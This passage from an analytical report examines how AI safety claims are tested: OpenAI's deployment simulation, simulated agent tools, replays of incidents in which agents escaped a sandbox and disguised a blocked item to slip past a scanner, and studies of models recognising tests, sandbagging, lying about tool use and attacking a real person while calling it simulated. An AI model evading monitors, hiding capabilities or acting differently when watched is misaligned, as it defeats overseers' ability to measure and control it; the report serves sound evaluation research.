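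The gap between a generated world and reality can be measured, but each measurement covers only the scenes that someone has recreated. Choromanski and colleagues measured it by recreating generated scenes on a real table. Oefinger and colleagues go too far in calling the gap "immeasurable" on the grounds that no recording exists of the futures the model generates, and L4 itself requires such a measurement.

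The proposal also has gaps. It does not specify a minimum correlation or a number of real trials for L4, and it does not require absolute failure rates to be right. World model X could pass L4 with a perfect correlation while understating every collision rate tenfold. No level limits how far developers may tune a policy against the world model used to evaluate it, or requires the policy and the world model to be trained on different data. The researchers present the levels as a first proposal and say that nobody has yet tested whether they are sufficient or in the right order. To support a claim about a failure rate, L4 would at least have to require a measured bound on the error in that rate. For rare failures, measuring that bound again takes more real trials than anyone can run.

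## Simulating the deployment of a language model

Unlike makers of cars and robots, a company that runs a chatbot has a large record of what its customers ask for. Deployment simulation uses this record to test a candidate model by having it continue old conversations. The rate at which the model misbehaves serves as a forecast, which the developer can check against real traffic after release.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked the method this way at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. The results are encouraging for fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chat, but they give much less support to a claim like the coding agent's, which concerns rare and severe actions.

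### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps. First, the developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message. For example, if a user planning a holiday with the older model asks what the flights and hotel will cost altogether, the developer deletes the older model's answer and everything after it. Second, the candidate model answers the same message in an environment as close as possible to the real product.

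An automated audit then searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. In the fourth step, the developer writes grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and freezes them together with the predicted rates. In the last step, after release, the same AI graders label a sample of the new model's real conversations.

Random sampling helps make test scenarios representative of deployment. A type of request that makes up 1% of traffic makes up about 1% of the test, and nobody has to guess which requests will cause trouble. But the sample represents only the traffic it came from. Williams and colleagues left out corporate accounts, software that calls the model directly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

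The candidate writes only one response, so the user never reacts to it, and the earlier answers in the conversation still come from the older model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies about tool use in both samples, the forecast can exactly match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate.

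### Did the forecasts beat simpler ones?

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, eleven of harmful content and nine of other behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, which uses real prompts that had previously made models misbehave and covers nine of the content categories. Over three releases, the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

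Three of the older test's six misses were on extremism. It recorded no extremist content from any of the models, so it predicted no change each time, which counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the older test 7 out of 10. The simulation's correct predictions on extremism were fragile because, if its samples contained about 200,000 responses each, each predicted change was a difference of roughly one flagged response. Failing to detect any extremism is a real weakness in the older test, but the gap between 92% and 54% overstates the simulation's advantage in other categories.

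A safety case needs the rate as well as the direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Those figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that preserves this pattern will correlate well with the observed rates. The simplest forecast is that every rate will stay where it was under GPT-5.2. Its correlation with the published rates for GPT-5.4 is about 0.87, against 0.88 for the simulation, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

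Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast, and the results did not support it (*p* = 0.66). For each category, they calculated

score = −[*r* ln *f* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *f*)],

where *f* is the forecast rate and *r* the real one. A lower score is better, and the score rises steeply when the forecast is far too low for a common misbehaviour. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. These are some of the rates behind that result, per 100,000 responses:

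| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

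The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a developer who assumed no change would have missed. But its poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out that gain in the average score, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become about six times rarer, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of three.

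Underestimates are the dangerous errors in a safety case. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Suppose OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 for calculator hacking and multiplied every forecast by five as a precaution. The model would have passed with an adjusted forecast of 8.5 per 100,000, even though its real rate was three and a half times the limit.

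In the simulation's defence, Williams and colleagues observe that it did better where rates really changed. Its error was smaller than the no-change forecast's in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be. A developer can, however, see in advance where the simulation predicts a large change. For GPT-5.4, it predicted that eight categories would rise or fall by a factor of at least 1.5 from their previous real rates. Five moved in the predicted direction, and the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) moved the opposite way.

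### Forecasts revised after release

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They did not look at the real results until the next day, so the April forecasts were blind to the outcome. However, these forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

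The March forecasts were not significantly better than those based on Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.13), but the revised April forecasts were (*p* = 0.006). Williams and colleagues then found two mistakes in the data for the simpler forecasts, both of which had favoured the simulation. After correction, the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts was only just significant (*p* = 0.047). They caution that this result is not confirmatory, since they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective from the start.

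The March forecasts give reviewers the best indication of how the method would have performed in a real decision. A developer could make later forecasts more useful by freezing the pipeline from before release until the comparison is complete.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations, which became available after release. Since the requests then come from the same traffic, a difference from the real rate points to the environment. Comparing this run with the forecast, which used openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, isolates the effect of the openings. The two errors multiply:

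real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate on own openings) × (rate on own openings / forecast).

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. In other categories, the environment's error and the remaining error partly cancelled, so the forecasts looked more accurate than the simulation was.

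Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was running the model through software that differed from the real product's, and they have since fixed this. OpenAI regards a fault of this kind as good news, because engineers can repair a software environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. That seems reasonable, but the study includes no new chat forecasts to show how much the fix helped.

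A developer can look for such faults before release by simulating the outgoing model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones, which are already known. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and its real rate was 56.0. Scaling GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 up by the same ratio gives about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. However, the same correction would have made the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing worse, so one model's error is only a rough guide to the next model's.

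Openings also go out of date. During a single model's deployment, the rates often varied more from week to week than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the product's instructions then. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using the most recent conversations. Even recent conversations don't help with a feature that the older model lacked. If the new model is the first that can make payments, no old conversation will show how people ask it to pay for things.

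### Simulating an agent's tools

A chatbot answers mostly with text, but a coding agent may answer by running hundreds of commands, each depending on the results of earlier ones. The developer cannot rebuild every server that the commands would reach, and running an unreleased agent on the real servers could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a language model write the tools' responses instead. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had worked with Codex running on GPT-5.4, and had its successor, GPT-5.5, redo the last part of each. The tool simulator, which was also GPT-5.4, had four resources:

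- The recording of the original session let it return the same result whenever the agent gave the same command.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container, let it run commands that needed no outside connection.
- A database of commands and responses from other sessions showed it what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services let it look up what a request would probably have returned.

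To test realism, the team gave another copy of GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. A judge that cannot tell them apart would pick the simulated ending half the time. The judge picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had none of the four resources, and in 49.5% when it had all of them.

This is a large improvement, but the same model wrote and judged the responses, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that an environment is artificial, and that newer models are better at spotting them. The win rate is also an average, so it would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points if 1 session in 1,000 contained an absurd response that the judge always noticed.

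The resources help the simulator least when the agent does something new. Williams and colleagues note that the recording is less useful if the new model takes a very different path from the old one. Read-only access can show that a database exists, but not what happens after the agent deletes it. The tool simulator then has to generate a response without a record of the real result, as a world model does when a manoeuvre is missing from its recordings.

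For a claim about severe actions, the realism of the simulator's response to the action matters less, because the developer has already seen the failure once the agent issues the command to delete the database. Everything that leads up to the command still has to be realistic. Unexpected tool failures are especially important, since Williams and colleagues say that they often induce misaligned behaviour, and the recordings help to reproduce them.

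The team also had GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions and compared the rates of misaligned behaviour with those in the real sessions. OpenAI describes the two sets of rates as "just about, within error bars". The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study reports no real rates for GPT-5.5 to check this against. The check on GPT-5.4 is still more relevant to a safety case than the realism test, because it compares how the agent behaved rather than how the transcripts looked.

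### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, whose users had agreed to their release. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last response in 100,000 of them. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

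Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An evaluator can use such predictions to distinguish misbehaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses from misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000, but they are too imprecise for checking a model against a limit.

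WildChat did worst on the six categories most closely related to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. A few extreme errors probably inflate this number, since they put the average error for all the misalignment categories at only 3.6 times. WildChat did badly on these six because the sampled conversations contain little that resembles an agent working through a long task. About two-thirds have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of only a greeting.

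Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning often contains the evidence.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models that appeared in both. Old chats may therefore reveal high-stakes risks, but Sheahan and Carroll also consider the possibility that both rankings mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts and poor judgement about what to refuse. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is only weak evidence about rare, severe behaviour.

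### Failures too rare to sample

The method would be unsuitable for very rare failures even with perfect openings and tools. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs independently in 1 conversation out of 10 million, and a developer simulates 1 million. The expected number of failures is 0.1, so the chance of seeing none is about e^(−0.1), or 90%. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

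An audit may miss a kind of misbehaviour that occurs only once. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour when they audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. Assuming that the audit would always detect a new kind that occurred at least 10 times, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

The evidence for the assumption is thin. In a retrospective test, the audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This is useful because no existing test checked for that behaviour. But it is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

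OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The coding agent's limit of 1 in 100,000 sessions is barely above this. Errors in the simulated environment make the problem worse, because they multiply the bound from a clean run. The developer's 300,000 clean sessions bound the simulated rate at 1 in 100,000. If severe actions are 21 times rarer in simulation than in reality, as was roughly the case for calculator hacking, the real rate could be as high as about 1 in 5,000.

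Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which could greatly reduce the number of simulated conversations needed, but only if the old data contains risky openings and someone can recognise them. For failures that depend on a new capability, they recommend other tests that directly target the severe behaviour.

### Replaying past incidents

A developer can also replay a past incident with a new safeguard added to check whether the safeguard would have helped. OpenAI reported two such incident replays in 2026, one with a live model and one with a recording.

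OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work unattended for long periods and sometimes got around the restrictions on it. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows whole sessions and can stop them. It then reran the model in a small set of environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. It did not publish the number of sessions or actions.

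The model chose its actions anew in this replay, so it could respond to the safeguards. But OpenAI warns that it might not repeat the original behaviour, because of chance and because the reconstruction is imperfect. A session in which the model happens to behave well does not test the monitor. To separate the safeguards' effect from chance, OpenAI would have to run each environment many times, both with and without the safeguards.

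In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a larger monitoring system, whose components range from probes of a model's internal activity to AI agents that investigate suspicious sessions. OpenAI tested it on the recorded activity of agents that had escaped from an isolated test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Business Today reported that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original incident.

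The replay shows that the new monitors can recognise this behaviour early. The evidence is realistic in one important respect, because the agents really did these things rather than a tester imagining them. But according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in the original evaluations. So some of the improvement may come simply from switching monitors on. The site also points out that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

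OpenAI also believes, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, that the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity" well before the agents reached outside services. The recording cannot establish this, because it shows only what the agents did when nobody interfered. It is good evidence until the safeguard changes something the agents can observe. A silent monitor changes nothing before its first alert, so the 30-minute figure is sound, but an intervention would have changed what happened in the 30 hours that followed.

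How much this matters depends on the safeguard. If the security team shuts down every agent at once, the agents cannot react, and the main uncertainty is how quickly people respond. If the safeguard blocks one action or pauses one session, the agents may try something else. In a case OpenAI described in July, a scanner blocked one of the model's attempts, and the model disguised the forbidden item until the scanner no longer recognised it. A recording from before the scanner existed would contain only the undisguised attempt, and a replay would show the scanner stopping it.

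A live incident in September provides some evidence about the human response, which the October replay had to leave out, but it is only a single case. When a model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

OpenAI expanded its monitors in response to the July incident, so detecting that incident in a replay is weak evidence that they would detect a different one. Similarly, a simulator's fit to the data used to tune it is weak evidence of its accuracy. A replay of an incident also does not measure false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert in every session would pass the replay, but the security team would soon learn to ignore it. After the first replay, OpenAI adjusted its safeguards to interrupt users less often, so the results of that replay may not apply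 to the later version.

A stronger test would mix ordinary sessions with incidents that the monitors' designers had never seen, and would report missed incidents and false alarms separately. It still wouldn't show how the agents react, so the developer also needs live trials such as red-teaming, in which people or AI agents try to defeat the monitors and can change their approach when an attempt fails.

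## When the tested system recognises the simulation

Even a live trial shows only how an agent behaves during a trial. Engineers who test a bridge by parking loaded lorries on it do not have this problem, because steel responds to weight in the same way whether or not it is being tested. The same is true of an engine on a test stand, unless someone has tampered with it. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

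Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and may then behave differently in a simulator than with customers. If the coding agent did this, the premise that it behaves in the simulator as it would outside would be false, however realistic its simulated tools were.

### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

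Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Simulation awareness is a model's belief that its surroundings are not real, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. For example, the coding agent might decide that a server is a mock-up its user built for practice. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, labels the two separately. Under its rules, an agent that notices the clock advancing only when it uses a tool, but never suspects an evaluation, is simulation-aware.

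Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. Suppose the developer argues that the coding agent could not break out of a locked container even if it tried, because it failed in all 50 attempts. An agent that failed on purpose would have the same record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that systems may conceal their true capabilities, and outside reviewers raised the same concern about a Google DeepMind safety case. But a model can recognise a test and still do its best, and a low score may only reflect poor instructions from the testers.

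A model can detect a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour, so detection, mention and change in behaviour need separate measurements. Williams and colleagues made several of these measurements for GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's study of deployment simulation.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A detector calls the transcript an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
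| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how its overseers work ("metagaming") | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the whole transcript and had to classify it, so its score measures how well the model can recognise a simulation when asked. It mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real conversations largely involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The other two measures count what GPT-5.2 wrote in its private reasoning without being asked.

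When GPT-5.2 continued its own real conversations in a simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. This is strong evidence that starting from real conversations removes most of the cues that reveal a simulation of ordinary chat. The evidence is weaker for a new model, which would continue conversations containing another model's answers, and for agents whose tools are simulated.

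None of these figures shows whether GPT-5.2 behaved differently. A monitor judged that awareness influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment, but the monitor had to rely on the model's own account of its reasons.

### Errors in both directions

A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than it would in deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute encountered this problem when it tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 60% of runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software belonging to people outside the exercise. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3% of runs, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did.

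Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of this large apparent improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to recognise that the exercise was an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, but identified the purpose in 45% when the researchers asked afterwards.

Simulation awareness can cause the opposite error, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may take harmful actions it would otherwise avoid. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% and the other models in less than 10%.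 The researchers believe simulation awareness may have driven some of Astra's behaviour. Astra found a real bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, but it also reported errors that reviewers could not find, in one case after miscounting the characters in a file's fingerprint.

Dismissing such attacks as play-acting would be a mistake, because a model may also describe a real target as simulated. In July 2026, during one of the institute's own hacking exercises, Mythos 5 attacked a real programmer while describing the programmer as simulated. When the researchers later questioned the model, it often argued that the programmer must be an AI agent because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

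They recommend treating harmful actions in a simulator as important evidence of misalignment even if the model said it was in a simulation. This is sound advice for finding faults, but Astra's 32% may still be too high as an estimate of the rate, and nobody can say by how much.

A model might also misbehave because it thinks the testers want it to. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues for this explanation. It reports that strengthening a model's internal features for sycophancy (the tendency to please people) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening its features for scheming. This result links sycophancy to evaluation awareness, but does not by itself show that sycophancy causes the misbehaviour.

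*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, controlling a simulated robot arm, had to decide whether to pour bleach into hydrochloric acid, a mixture that releases chlorine gas. The model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then added, "But the eval probably wants the pour done," and poured the bleach.

### Does awareness cause the difference?

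That episode was unusual, because overall DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted more safely when its reasoning showed evaluation awareness. Alt gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks, each with a harmless-sounding instruction and a hazard in the scene, such as a curtain hanging just above a candle that the robot has to light. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took the hazardous action in 24% of the episodes with evaluation awareness (62 of 255) and in 39% of the others (159 of 405). Alt concludes that if this holds generally, tests of robots in simulation will underestimate how often they act unsafely in deployment.

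But each task came in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm, and the settings differed in both awareness and danger. These are the counts for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, out of 110 episodes in each setting:

| Setting | Suspected a test | Acted unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about an imagined robot | 67 | 2 |
| Chat with the model as the robot | 47 | 1 |
| Image of the scene | 36 | 23 |
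| Written plan of robot commands | 63 | 54 |
| Step-by-step control, text reports | 10 | 53 |
| Step-by-step control, simulated arm | 32 | 88 |

The model suspected a test most often in the first chat setting, where it almost never acted unsafely. If awareness had no effect within any setting, the aware episodes in each setting would be unsafe at that setting's rate. About 71 of the 255 aware episodes would then be unsafe, or 28%, compared with 37% of the other episodes. The mix of settings therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 15-point gap. The rest of the gap comes from there being 62 unsafe aware episodes instead of 71. That difference is at the edge of what chance would produce even if all the episodes were independent, and Alt's repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

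The remainder could also have a common cause. An obvious hazard may make a model both suspect a test and refuse, even if the suspicion doesn't affect its decision. Alt found that models often suspected a test when early versions of the benchmark started with the hazard, so later versions put one or two ordinary tasks first.

To test whether awareness of being evaluated causes a model to behave differently, researchers have to change that awareness while keeping the task the same. Some have edited sentences about evaluation in a model's reasoning, and others have used steering, which alters its internal activity directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as mixed. Editing the reasoning changed how often models took covert actions in one study, but in another it had at most small effects on the answers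 of openly available models. The effect of steering on safety-related behaviour varied in size between models, and sometimes in direction. Developers therefore cannot assume that an effect measured in someone else's model will have the same size or direction in their own.

The institute's study of the July incident shows that a model's stated belief may not drive its actions. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted its malicious code, with simulated tools in place of the internet. They added up to 16 statements to its summary of the work so far, indicating that the programmer or the internet was real. With more of these statements, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever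 conclusion lets it finish the task. If they are right, its claim that the programmer was simulated was more an excuse for the attack than a cause of it.

### When a model does not mention the test

Developers mostly look for evaluation awareness by having an AI grader search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model made such remarks too often. That decision was reasonable, but the absence of such remarks does not show that a test is valid.

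A model's spontaneous remarks about being tested can be a misleading measure of how often it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues report that when the AI Security Institute asked two Anthropic models after each interaction whether they had been in an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of the evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. The rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, so a reviewer who saw only the remarks would have concluded that the tests had become more convincing.

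Discarding the sessions with remarks about being tested would not help much. If Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of a set of sessions as tests and mentioned it in 2.3%, it would have recognised about 44% of the rest. This may overstate the problem, because asking the model whether a session was a test can prompt the suspicion.

Fixing a simulator's visible flaws can also stop a system from mentioning the simulation while it still believes it is in one. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) tested AI agents that ran a simulated space habitat. At first, the agents described the habitat as a simulation in their reports, partly because its sensor clocks started from zero. After the researchers corrected such details, no agent called it a simulation in any of 672 episodes. The paper notes that agents could reveal their beliefs outside these reports, and that the corrections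 cannot guarantee that an agent takes the habitat to be real. In Alt's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 showed no evaluation awareness in 603 hazardous episodes, but the researcher could see only summaries of its reasoning.

Researchers would therefore like to detect a model's awareness of being tested from its internal activity, but to check their detectors they need to know when that awareness is present. Donnelly and colleagues built a model for this purpose by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a § sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, the trained model put the sign in 99.7% of its answers, although its reasoning mentioned a test question in only 17%.

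They then tried three kinds of detector on the model's activity before the sign appeared:

- Linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern associated with evaluations.
- The Jacobian Lens, which translates internal activity into the words it makes more likely.
- Activation Oracles, copies of the model trained to answer questions about its internal activity.

None of the detectors consistently did better than chance, although the trained model was responding to obvious cues. The researchers had built all the detectors on the original Qwen model so that they could not simply learn what the sign meant. That choice may have caused some of the failure, because training could have changed the patterns the detectors looked for.

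The § sign is also an imperfect record of whether the model knows it is being tested. On one set of tests for misbehaving agents, the model produced the sign in only 0.4% of runs, even when it was told in its instructions that it was in an evaluation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about exam-like questions than about the coding agent's long sessions. Even so, a developer cannot currently cite a detector's failure to flag awareness as proof that the agent believed the simulation was real.

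### Making tests harder to recognise

Instead of trying to detect awareness, evaluators can give the tested model fewer signs that it is in a simulation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) tests two ways of doing this in Petri, where an auditor model invents a scenario and writes everything the tested model sees.

In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and the auditor revises it, for two rounds. Another copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. The second technique, DISH, which is for coding agents, runs the tested model inside the program that customers would use, such as Claude Code, so that the model receives the program's real instructions and tool descriptions.

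To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the tested model one complete test transcript and one real transcript, and asked it to rank them. The realism win rate is how often it ranked the test as more realistic. Indistinguishable transcripts would score 50%. They regard this as closer to an upper bound on awareness, and spontaneous remarks as a lower bound. Critique refinement had these effects in 149 scenarios:

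| Tested model | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

In a separate set of coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were not statistically significant. Combining DISH with a form of critique refinement worked best for every model.

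These are real gains from a very low base. Some of the improvement may be specific to the measure, because copies of the tested model both chose the drafts and judged the finished transcripts. Other models scored spontaneous remarks, and those scores also fell, although the drop for GPT-5.5 was unclear because it made so few such remarks to begin with.

The remarks fell much faster than the ability to tell tests from real use. In an earlier version of the experiment, the average score for remarks by Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 19% of the maximum to under 1%. Its realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, so the model could still pick out the test in 89% of comparisons. Comparing two transcripts side by side is easier than spotting a test from the inside, but the model clearly kept this ability after its remarks had nearly disappeared.

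Realism also has drawbacks. Making each step more plausible tends to draw the auditor away from the situation it was supposed to create, and with GPT-5.5 the score for keeping to the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In the more realistic tests, concerning behaviour decreased in GPT-5.5 but increased in the other three models. GPT-5.5's concerning actions had mostly been drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in response to blatant wrongdoing that the realistic scenarios no longer contained. The method also lets copies of a model influence that model's own test, which a scheming model could exploit. The researchers saw no sign of this but did not examine it closely.

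Dramatic scenarios are part of the problem because they are suspicious in themselves. To remove this factor, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first request from each of 50 real coding sessions and had the auditor simulate the rest. Neither technique alone brought the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%, so the simulated surroundings still revealed the test even when the work was ordinary.

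### Putting a limit on the effect

A developer who can't rule out awareness may still be able to limit the damage it does to the argument. Suppose the coding agent recognises the test in a share *a* of simulated sessions. Let *c* be its failure rate in those sessions and *u* its failure rate in the others. Then

simulated rate = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

The rate that matters for deployment is *u*. If awareness only makes the agent more careful, the worst case is that it never fails when it recognises the test. Then *c* is zero, and

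*u* = simulated rate/(1 − *a*).

The detection rates for GPT-5.2 show how much realism affects the strength of the evidence. If the agent recognised 98.9% of its 300,000 clean sessions, only about 3,300 would be informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,100. If it recognised every session, there would be no bound. In simulated deployment, the detection rate was at most 14% (2.6 times 5.38%), which would raise the bound only to about 1 in 86,000.

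This calculation assumes that the recognised sessions are otherwise like the rest, but the sessions that offer the agent a chance to do serious harm may be the ones that look staged. Suppose 1% of sessions contain an unguarded production password, and the agent recognises all of these as tests and no others. Then *a* is only 1% and the bound barely changes, yet the simulation provides no evidence about the sessions in which severe actions are likely. The developer therefore needs to measure recognition separately in the dangerous sessions.

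Varied tests can provide an estimate of *u* when failures are fairly common. Suppose the agent recognises 80% of sessions in an obvious version of a test and overwrites a wanted file in 2% of them. In a more realistic version, it recognises 30% and overwrites a file in 4.5%. Solving the equations for the two versions together gives a failure rate of 1% when the agent recognises the test and 6% when it does not. The estimate depends on the accuracy of both recognition rates, and it assumes that the more realistic version did not make the task harder in some other way.

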